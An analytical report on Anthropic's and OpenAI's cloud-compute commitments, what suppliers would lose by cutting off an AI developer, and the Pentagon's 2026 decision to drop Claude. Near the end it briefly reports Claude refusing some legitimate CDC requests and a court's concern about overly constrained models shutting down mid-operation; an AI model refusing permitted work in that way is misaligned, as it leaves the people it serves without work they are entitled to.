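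Anthropic has committed to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to its IPO filing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). These minimums total $269.4 billion.

Spread evenly over the life of each contract, Anthropic's minimum payments come to about $16 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $7 billion for Microsoft. Google Cloud's revenue was running at about $123 billion a year in the September quarter, so Anthropic's minimum equals roughly 13 per cent of Google Cloud's current revenue. That figure excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay Google and other providers for TPU capacity delivered from 2028 to 2031. Microsoft's $7 billion is only about 5 per cent of Azure's current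 revenue. Actual payments will start lower and rise as capacity arrives, and the clouds' other revenue will probably grow too.

Some of Anthropic's other contracts are larger per year. The Broadcom leases average about $32 billion a year over five years. SpaceXAI would receive about $37 billion a year at full delivery ($3.1 billion a month), although either side can end that contract early. Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale and about $41.3 billion from Lambda. Both are specialist clouds much smaller than Google or Amazon, so Anthropic could easily become the largest customer of either.

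Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, not counting leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has since signed about $245 billion more in minimum commitments, including leases.

Anthropic left the total for its computing commitments blank in its public filing. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782 billion to $807 billion. MarketWatch also got up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautioned that this figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. The firm commitments alone are smaller, but still very large for a company with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

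OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so its total is harder to establish. Its $250 billion promise to Microsoft and its agreement with Oracle come to over $550 billion. Amazon announced in February 2026 that OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to an earlier $38 billion contract, which brings the sum to about $690 billion. This sum combines announcements from different dates, includes money OpenAI has already paid, and omits the Ohio leases and other deals, so comparing the two developers' totals doesn't show which owes more.

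### Whether the developers can pay

A backlog becomes revenue only to the extent that the customer can pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five Anthropic deals with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. Anthropic would have to more than double its revenue or keep raising money from investors to pay for what it has ordered.

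OpenAI's position looks similar. News emerged on 8 October 2026 that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was nearer $50 billion than $70 billion. At September's rate, its payments to Microsoft alone come to $40 billion a year, or four-fifths of $50 billion. OpenAI also has to pay staff and several other suppliers, so investors' money almost certainly pays for part of its computing.

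After the news, several suppliers' shares fell by between 3 and 8 per cent. The news may have caused the falls, since lower revenue makes OpenAI less likely to pay for everything it has ordered, but there were other possible causes. Hindustan Times describes a broader fall in technology shares that month, along with reports that Anthropic's growth was slowing and worries that spending on AI was outpacing demand. Comparing these suppliers with similar companies that had no large contracts with OpenAI would better show whether the news contributed.

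Even if the news did cause the falls, they would be a poor estimate of what a supplier would lose by cutting off a project. Investors were reacting to doubts about whether OpenAI could pay, whereas the supplier might be turning away a customer that can pay. The supplier could also rent the capacity to someone else. It might find a new customer quickly if demand for AI computing was strong, but much less easily in a month when investors doubted that demand.

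### Large clouds can absorb a loss that specialists cannot

Microsoft could lose OpenAI and remain very profitable. Its operating profit in the September quarter was $45.9 billion. If it had lost the $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI and its costs had stayed the same, it would still have made $35.9 billion on revenue of $82.3 billion.

Microsoft's resilience comes mostly from its other businesses. *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) and Infobae both report that Azure brought in $33.2 billion, only 36 per cent of the company's revenue. Much of the rest comes from products such as office software and Windows. Amazon and Google also have large retail and advertising businesses. These companies can cover the cost of an empty data centre with income from their other businesses, and can use some of the idle chips for their own products.

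A specialist cloud is far less able to absorb the loss of a large customer. It typically borrows to buy chips, rents them to a few customers and repays the debt from the rent. Suppose one has annual revenue of $10 billion and costs of $9 billion that it cannot quickly cut, mostly interest, wear on the chips and power contracts. If it loses a customer that provides 30 per cent of its revenue, its $1 billion annual profit becomes a $2 billion loss until it finds a replacement. Lenders might also refuse to refinance its debt.

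Nvidia believes that AI clouds and AI developers currently cannot get enough investment-grade financing, the cheaper borrowing available to companies that lenders consider safe. Under a new arrangement, it has taken on some of the risk by promising to rent capacity from certain AI clouds, which can take that capacity back and sell it to other customers at better rates. These promises totalled $36 billion in July 2026. If one of those clouds lost a big customer, Nvidia could end up paying for some of the idle chips it had sold.

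CoreWeave has become less dependent on its largest customer. Microsoft provided 62 per cent of its revenue in 2024, about twice its largest customer's share in September 2026. But large companies such as Microsoft can rent from specialist clouds on behalf of an AI developer, so CoreWeave could still depend heavily on one developer even if its revenue came from several customers of moderate size.

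Oracle falls between the two groups. It has a long-established software business and made an operating profit of $20.6 billion in fiscal 2026, but its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus $23.7 billion because it spent heavily on data centres. If OpenAI does account for nearly half of Oracle's backlog, Oracle is building much of its new data-centre capacity for one customer that has yet to pay for most of it.

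## What a supplier would lose by stopping deliveries

A supplier that stops serving an AI developer keeps its chips and can rent them to someone else. When demand for computing is strong enough, the supplier might lose very little, even if that developer was its biggest source of revenue.

A supplier that stops deliveries earns nothing from the chips until a new customer starts using them, and that customer may pay less. Some equipment may suit the old customer's work and be worth little to anyone else. If the supplier also owns part of the project, its stake loses value.

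### A 30-month example

Suppose that a contract has 30 months left to run at $3.1 billion a month, the rate Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI once all the capacity arrives. The remaining payments total $93 billion. Let P be the monthly payment, N the number of months left, m the months the chips stand idle, and r the new customer's price as a fraction of the old one. The supplier's lost revenue is

P × [m + (N − m)(1 − r)]

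The result depends heavily on the state of the market, as two hypothetical cases show.

| Market | Idle months | New price | Lost while idle | Lost to the lower price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | 3 | 90% of the old | $9.3 billion | $8.4 billion | $17.7 billion (19%) |
| Slump | 12 | 50% of the old | $37.2 billion | $27.9 billion | $65.1 billion (70%) |

The supplier would save some electricity while the chips stood idle, but it would still pay interest and most of its other costs. It might also owe damages.

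If market prices have risen since the two sides signed, r can be more than 1 and the supplier may gain. With three idle months, the supplier breaks even if the new customer pays about 11 per cent more than the old one did. At 20 per cent more, it ends up $7.4 billion ahead.

Giving notice also reduces the supplier's loss. If the old customer pays through a 90-day notice period and a new one moves in the next day, the loss in the shortage case falls from $17.7 billion to $8.4 billion.

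### Scarce chips and cautious lenders

Rental prices in 2026 looked much more like the shortage than the slump, rising even though chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. An H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, rented for just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from another firm, Ornn Data, showing rises of 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100 between January and October.

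The cloud firm Nebius raised its on-demand prices for Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. IREN, a Bitcoin miner turned cloud firm, told investors in November that it had contracted H100s at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. What IREN did is close to what a supplier would do after a cutoff, and the doubled price corresponds to an r of 2.

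But IREN was operating only about 0.1 gigawatts of capacity in total. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, has more than 0.3 gigawatts, and Anthropic also rents other SpaceX capacity. Offering that many chips at once would probably push prices down.

A supplier's loss also depends on how much the old customer was paying. The first SpaceX deal gave Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). That comes to roughly $5.30 per chip per hour. This price was well above the August rate for an H100 and slightly below the rate for a B200, so SpaceX's resale price would have depended on which chips it had. By late November the B200 was renting for about $9.50 an hour, if the estimate in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) is right.

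These prices can also fall quickly. The Russian site iXBT reports that rental prices for the H100 and B200 dropped about 23 per cent below their January level during the first quarter before recovering. A supplier with 30 months of payments at stake can't count on today's price lasting that long.

Some suppliers could not afford even a short gap between customers. According to IT-Online, the research firm GlobalData found that specialist clouds were spending far more cash than they generated and that their net debt had risen sharply in 2026. IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, said that capital markets had become "more selective" in recent weeks. A cloud firm with loan payments due may run out of money during three idle months even if a better-paying customer is on the way.

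SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in October that new computing capacity was paying for itself in under a year at current prices, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. If so, SpaceX would lose future profit from a cutoff after the first year, but it would already have recovered the cost of the chips.

A cutoff could itself turn a shortage of chips into a slump in demand. If a leading project lost its computing, investors might decide that other AI developers were riskier than they had thought, leaving those developers with less money to rent the chips. But the project's customers would need to switch to other developers, who would then need more chips to serve them. This shift seems more likely when the reason for the cutoff, such as a serious safety breach, applies only to one project. A general loss of confidence in AI would make the slump more likely.

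### What the contracts allow

**SpaceXAI** is the supplier that could most easily withdraw. Its parent's share prospectus stated in May that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (Willison, 2026). Later that month, Elon Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel. According to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, he said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need it back at some point".

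Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, keeps each side's right to end the agreements on 90 days' notice. If either side gave notice as soon as the initial periods expired, the agreements would end in late April and late June 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). According to an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts, the deal would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite. His reply is weak evidence of what SpaceX would do, because a seller who wants a good price has reason to sound relaxed about losing a customer.

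SpaceX has at least one other large customer. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, and Musk says Google wants more compute. But if Google took over Anthropic's share, it might use some of it to free up other capacity for Anthropic, which would defeat the purpose of a cutoff.

SpaceX could also use the chips for its own Grok models, but that may be a poor substitute. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of mismatched chips and delays in the links.

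Google, Amazon and Microsoft have take-or-pay contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic described the Google terms in its draft prospectus, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". Amazon's terms are similar.

Take-or-pay terms protect a supplier whose customer wants to leave, but give little protection to a supplier that stops delivering. Anthropic can end these contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to correct it. Refusing to provide the capacity would presumably be such a breach unless another clause allowed it. A cloud firm that cut Anthropic off would therefore probably lose its right to the minimum payments and might also owe damages. It could avoid this by resuming deliveries in time, so a brief interruption is much less risky for the supplier than a permanent one.

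Broadcom's leases spread the loss from stopping deliveries across more parties. Neither side can cancel the leases except after a default, so Broadcom could not lawfully cancel them to punish conduct it disliked. Under one $63 billion arrangement, a new company backed by banks and the investment firm Blackstone buys the equipment from Broadcom and leases it to Anthropic, with deliveries expected from 2027. Broadcom is paid at the sale, but it has guaranteed part of the investors' potential losses.

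According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, if the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the investors would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion.

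The resale price matters more here because the equipment is specialised. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers use them. Google might want them, but with few other possible buyers, it could bargain for a low price.

Google could also lose money on data centre leases. It has guaranteed leases on data centres that supply space and power for TPUs, and could owe up to $44 billion if the tenants defaulted on every lease, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. If Google stopped providing cloud capacity to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue would fall. If Anthropic then missed its lease payments, Google might have to pay some of the landlords.

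Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults could make much of what Anthropic owes on its chip leases due immediately. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so one supplier's withdrawal alone would be unlikely to cause a default.

### Amazon's and Google's shares

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $23 billion. Bloomberg calculated, in figures published by Hindustan Times, that Amazon owns roughly 9 per cent of the company and holds notes it could convert into another 11 per cent, while Google owns at least 6.6 per cent.

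Suppose Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, close to its $965 billion valuation in May, and a cutoff halves its value. Amazon would lose $45 billion on its 9 per cent stake alone, or about $100 billion if its notes had already converted into shares. Google would lose at least $33 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, so even a $45 billion loss would equal about four years of payments. Amazon could lose more as a shareholder than as a supplier, particularly if it could quickly rent the chips to someone else.

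These would be paper losses, and both companies would still be ahead on their investments, but the losses would affect reported profits. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. A fall in Anthropic's value could reverse gains like these.

Amazon and Google get little direct control from their shares. According to the blogger thezvi's reading of the filing, both hold non-voting shares, while Anthropic's founders control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the voting power on normal matters. So the stakes make a cutoff more expensive for these suppliers without giving them votes to change the project's conduct instead.

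### Who is trapped once the data centre is built

Before signing a contract, a developer can choose among several suppliers and a supplier among several customers. Afterwards, each may have invested so much in the deal that leaving is costly, which lets the other demand better terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian give the example of a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day, because the owner would still do no better by leasing to someone else.

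A supplier that stopped deliveries would lose the difference between what its present customer pays and what the next-best customer would pay. In the 30-month example, that difference is $310 million a month in the shortage and $1.55 billion a month in the slump, before counting idle time.

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Oliver Williamson described "dedicated assets" as capacity that a supplier adds only because a particular customer has promised to buy a lot of it. If the customer leaves early, the supplier has far more capacity than it can use. A data centre built for one AI developer fits this description well. The building and its power connection cannot move, though other developers can use them if the location and design suit their needs.

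The developer can also be vulnerable to its supplier. Anthropic buys most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but from early 2027 SpaceXAI will be able to withdraw the capacity it provides with 90 days' notice. Anthropic would then have to buy short-term capacity, which it says usually costs more, or do less work. SpaceXAI could therefore threaten to cancel in order to demand a higher price. Anthropic lists among its risks that suppliers might "reprice", reduce or end its computing capacity.

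Whether the supplier or the developer depends more on the other is largely a matter of market conditions. In a shortage, the supplier can find another customer more easily than the developer can find more chips. In a slump, the developer can find cheap capacity elsewhere, while the supplier struggles to find customers for its data centers. The type of equipment also matters, because the owner of a TPU cluster has fewer possible customers than the owner of Nvidia chips.

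Contracts can move this risk from one side to the other. Take-or-pay terms stop the customer from using the threat of leaving to lower the price, while payment in advance leaves the customer more exposed if the supplier fails to deliver. One of IREN's new five-year contracts includes a prepayment of about 90 per cent of the cost of the chips, so the customer has much more money at stake from the start than IREN does. If IREN failed to deliver, it would presumably have to return at least some of the prepayment.

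Williamson also argued that one side can reassure the other by giving it a "hostage", something valuable that the first side would lose if it behaved badly. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic partly serve this purpose, because each company would damage its own investment by cutting off Anthropic's supplies.

### Spreading work across several kinds of chip

A project that uses several kinds of chip can respond to a cutoff by moving its most valuable work to its remaining suppliers' chips. Suppose it buys equal amounts of computing from four suppliers, and the least valuable quarter of its work produces 10 per cent of the total value. If it can move work freely, it can drop that quarter and lose only 10 per cent of the value, whichever supplier cuts it off. If it can't, and the cutoff hits the chips running its most valuable work, it might lose half.

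When a project buys from many small suppliers, each supplier's threat to stop deliveries is weaker, but it also costs less to carry out because the supplier has less revenue at stake. The threat may therefore be believable even though a cutoff might achieve very little.

Anthropic has software for spreading work across different chips, but it says that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make them less efficient. In a shortage, the other suppliers may have no spare capacity. A developer that uses different chips also still depends on the factory that makes most of them.

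SpaceXAI, the supplier that could most easily end its deal, would also receive the most from Anthropic each year. At full delivery, it would be paid about $37 billion a year, or roughly 36 per cent of the combined average annual cost of Anthropic's five largest deals.

### When the supplier is also a rival

A supplier that sells its own AI models could recover some of its losses by winning the project's customers, and Anthropic's accounts indicate roughly how much.

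Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If a cutoff prevented Anthropic from serving its customers and Google won a fifth of that business, Google would gain about $13 billion a year in revenue. That is close to the $16 billion a year it would give up in minimum payments from Anthropic. Google could also rent some of the chips Anthropic had been using to others. Microsoft could gain even if customers went to OpenAI, because it receives a share of OpenAI's revenue.

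The three big clouds also earn fees by selling access to Claude. These sales accounted for 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The clouds would lose those fees if Claude disappeared, but many customers would probably switch to another model on the same cloud.

Rivalry might not be enough to make a supplier cut Anthropic off. One supplier's withdrawal might only slow Anthropic down, and most of Anthropic's customers might choose a developer other than that supplier. Amazon and Google would lose money on their shares in Anthropic, and cutting off a competitor would invite antitrust investigations.

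SpaceX's behaviour also suggests that rent has mattered more to it than rivalry. Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in February, yet SpaceX signed its first deals with the company in May and had more than doubled their monthly value by October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing to those two companies. This evidence covers only a period when rents were high and SpaceX was struggling to use at least one of its data centres itself.

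A supplier that competes with the AI project can also keep new capacity for itself or sell it to someone else, which costs much less than breaking a contract. This may partly explain why Anthropic has reportedly had trouble getting enough capacity from the big cloud companies. In a shortage, the supplier loses almost nothing by refusing to sell to the project, because the chips never stand idle and another customer will pay about the same price.

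## The Pentagon's dependence on Claude and its decision to drop it

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, dropped Claude. This was the fullest test so far of whether a government will give up an AI system that its military uses.

### How much the military relied on it

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out many undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

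Three other American AI companies won contracts of the same size, but they were slower to reach the classified networks. Tiron (2026) reported in March, in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, that until recently Anthropic's AI system had been the only one that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The military relied on it heavily, and many staff preferred it because it was easy to use.

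The CBS News article *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* cites two people who said the military used Claude in its strikes on Iran, which began the weekend after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces had also used it in the January operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. How much Claude contributed to either operation is not publicly known.

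In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. Claude sat on top of existing software, summarised information and had no connection to weapons. A system that ran operations would probably have been much harder to remove.

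### From a contract dispute to a ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human input. It argued that Claude was too unreliable for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that law and policy already restricted both uses, and that a vendor should have no say over lawful military operations.

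Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threat to compel Anthropic implied that the military could not do without Claude, which contradicted the threat to exclude the company.

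Anthropic refused. The main events that followed appear in Lin's ruling, Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief from the Congressional Research Service, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gives the Pentagon six months. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. |
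| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its offices 180 days to remove the products. |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and one designation. |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation. |
| 1 May | By this date the Pentagon has agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. |
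| 27 August | Lin rules that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one. |
| Early October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. |

The Pentagon kept negotiating for at least a day after the designation. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close here". Lin treated this as evidence that Michael did not regard the company as a hostile threat. The email also suggests the Pentagon still wanted Claude, on its own terms.

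### What it cost to leave

A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that replacing the model itself is simple.

Getting the replacement approved takes longer, because any new model has to pass strict security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret clearance. A vendor that already holds such clearances can move faster, which may be why OpenAI could announce a deal for the classified networks within hours of the ban. But getting the software running takes much longer than signing a deal.

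Engineers also had to replace Claude in each piece of software that used it. Much of this work fell to contractors. Their trade associations told Lin's court that members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government and had little guidance on how to handle work that Claude had helped produce.

Retraining staff may have taken the longest. People who had used Claude for months had learned which answers to double-check. A new model makes different mistakes, and Kahn worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's and miss the new ones. The heaviest users had the most to relearn because they had built the most customised ways of working.

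No public figures exist for these costs. The Pentagon declined to discuss the details of the transition with Scientific American, and the evidence on retraining is a forecast from March. There is no public comparison of how well the replacements do the same work.

### Whether the courts caused the delay

The Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Claude, compared with the six originally planned. Trump and Hegseth set the six-month period on 27 February, ten days before Anthropic sued. The chief information officer's 180-day deadline fell on 1 September.

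On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic and would finish by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Work on Maven, a Palantir system, had moved months earlier. Michael had a motive to make the move look easy, and the remaining tenth may have included the hardest cases. But if his figures are right, the Pentagon missed its own deadline by about a month.

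The court orders probably explain little of this. Lin's order of 26 March did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and expressly let it move to other vendors by lawful means. The appeals court left the second designation in force throughout. The Pentagon signed up other vendors and moved Maven while both cases were running.

The orders may have affected contracts more than software. Lin said Anthropic's federal contracts survived because of her March order, but the Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts after the designation. Even if the contracts survived, that would not explain why staff needed months to stop using Claude.

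Some civilian agencies dropped Claude faster than the military did. The federal personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. After Lin's March court order, the agency that runs the government's shared AI site restored Claude for civilian users who had lost it, while the military was still using it under a timetable its own leaders had chosen. The likeliest reason is that the military depended on Claude more and its networks were harder to change.

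### What has happened since October

A spokesperson told MeriTalk in early October that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors so that it could cover any government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the judges on 18 November to refuse.

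Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities", for supply-chain work or for things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer was narrower than the October statement and did not rule out other uses, but a loosely worded reply on television is weak evidence that any exist.

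### Did dependence protect Anthropic?

The government ordered the Pentagon to drop Anthropic's Claude a day or so before going to war, even though Claude was the only model it had been able to run in its classified cloud. This counts against the view that a military will protect a project because it uses the project's models.

The ban did not get the Pentagon what it had demanded either, as Anthropic kept both limits. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of its annualised revenue of $14 billion in February. Anthropic told Lin's court that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 if contractors left too, though it had a legal motive to give a high figure. It also said that dropping the limits would erode the purpose its founders had started the company for. In the terms of the earlier model, Anthropic would have lost more by complying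 than it expected to lose by refusing.

Hegseth may still have gained something by carrying out his threat, because other vendors now know what a refusal can lead to. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, but the appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation.

Because the Pentagon depended on Claude, the military kept using it for seven more months, a delay meant mainly to help the Pentagon. Hegseth wanted a "seamless transition", and Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it did not help, though it had already offered to help with a move to another vendor. The delay also helped Anthropic somewhat, since the company won its first court order before most of the phase-out had happened, but it did not win better terms.

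A phase-out can save the government a great deal. Suppose a military gets $100 million of value a month from a model, and substitutes could replace only 20 per cent of that in the first six months but 90 per cent afterwards. Dropping the model overnight would cost the military $480 million over those six months. If it keeps the old model while it prepares the new ones, it avoids that loss and pays only for running both. After that, it loses $10 million a month either way.

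I think the availability of substitutes best explains why the Pentagon dropped Claude. Hegseth cited other vendors three days before the ban, OpenAI signed at once, and eight companies had agreements nine weeks later. Most of these substitutes were not yet running on the classified networks when Hegseth acted, so he was counting on them to be running there soon. He seems to have been roughly right, though nobody outside the government can tell how much quality the military lost.

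The government was more flexible about a model it could not easily replace. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it within weeks of the designation. It is unclear whether the agency still uses it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its cyber capabilities.

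Officials may also not have coolly weighed costs and substitutes. Trump called Anthropic's leaders "Leftwing nut jobs", and the government might have banned Claude even if it had no good replacement. Officials did not all agree about the company. A senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban in September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

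### Why this was not an input cutoff

The Pentagon only stopped buying from Anthropic, which still had its chips and electricity and kept training models and serving other customers. The case therefore shows how much a military will tolerate to drop a vendor, but not whether a government would accept the wider losses from shutting down a project that much of the economy uses.

Cutting off Anthropic's chip supply might also disrupt the military less in the short term than banning Claude from its networks. Lin found that the models on Pentagon systems were fixed copies, which Anthropic could not change or switch off. If the government had cut off the chips instead, those copies could presumably have kept running on the military's own cloud services, though the military would have lost future models and technical help.

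Hegseth's order to contractors came closest to cutting off Anthropic's inputs. It barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so enforcing the order literally would have made them choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest AI customers.

No such choice arose. The Justice Department said in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an update from the law firm Wiley. Lin then ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order what she called a secondary boycott, a ban that forces third parties to stop dealing with the target. The government would need a firmer legal basis to make cloud firms cut off a domestic AI developer.

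When the Pentagon decided to drop Claude, several companies had models good enough for the job. If one project had been far ahead of all the others, the Pentagon would have had no comparable vendor to turn to.

### The fear that a vendor could cut off the military

The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might cut off the military's access to Claude. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic had wanted officials to call for permission in real time before making an exception to its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

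Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or access a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have had to train and deliver a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would then have tested. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could control the model remotely and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

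This leaves a vendor with slower ways of pressuring the military, such as refusing to supply its next model. The old model would keep working but gradually fall behind. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the military would not be very sensitive to such a refusal, and its vulnerability would depend on what other vendors could offer.

A vendor can also train a model that declines certain tasks. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, described the more serious prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

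The majority accepted that this was a supply-chain risk even though nobody had shown that Anthropic meant harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited past refusals, which Anthropic had since resolved. An analysis in the National Law Review says the majority's test was whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers necessary.

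Lin applied a different law, which defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. This difference between the laws is one reason both rulings can stand. Under them, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems but cannot punish Anthropic throughout the economy.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the best case for the majority's view. The institute, which supported the government in the appeals court, argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology is a danger whatever its intentions. This is hard to dispute as a description of dependence, but it applies to almost any supplier of a complex product, so it gives officials very wide discretion over whom to exclude.

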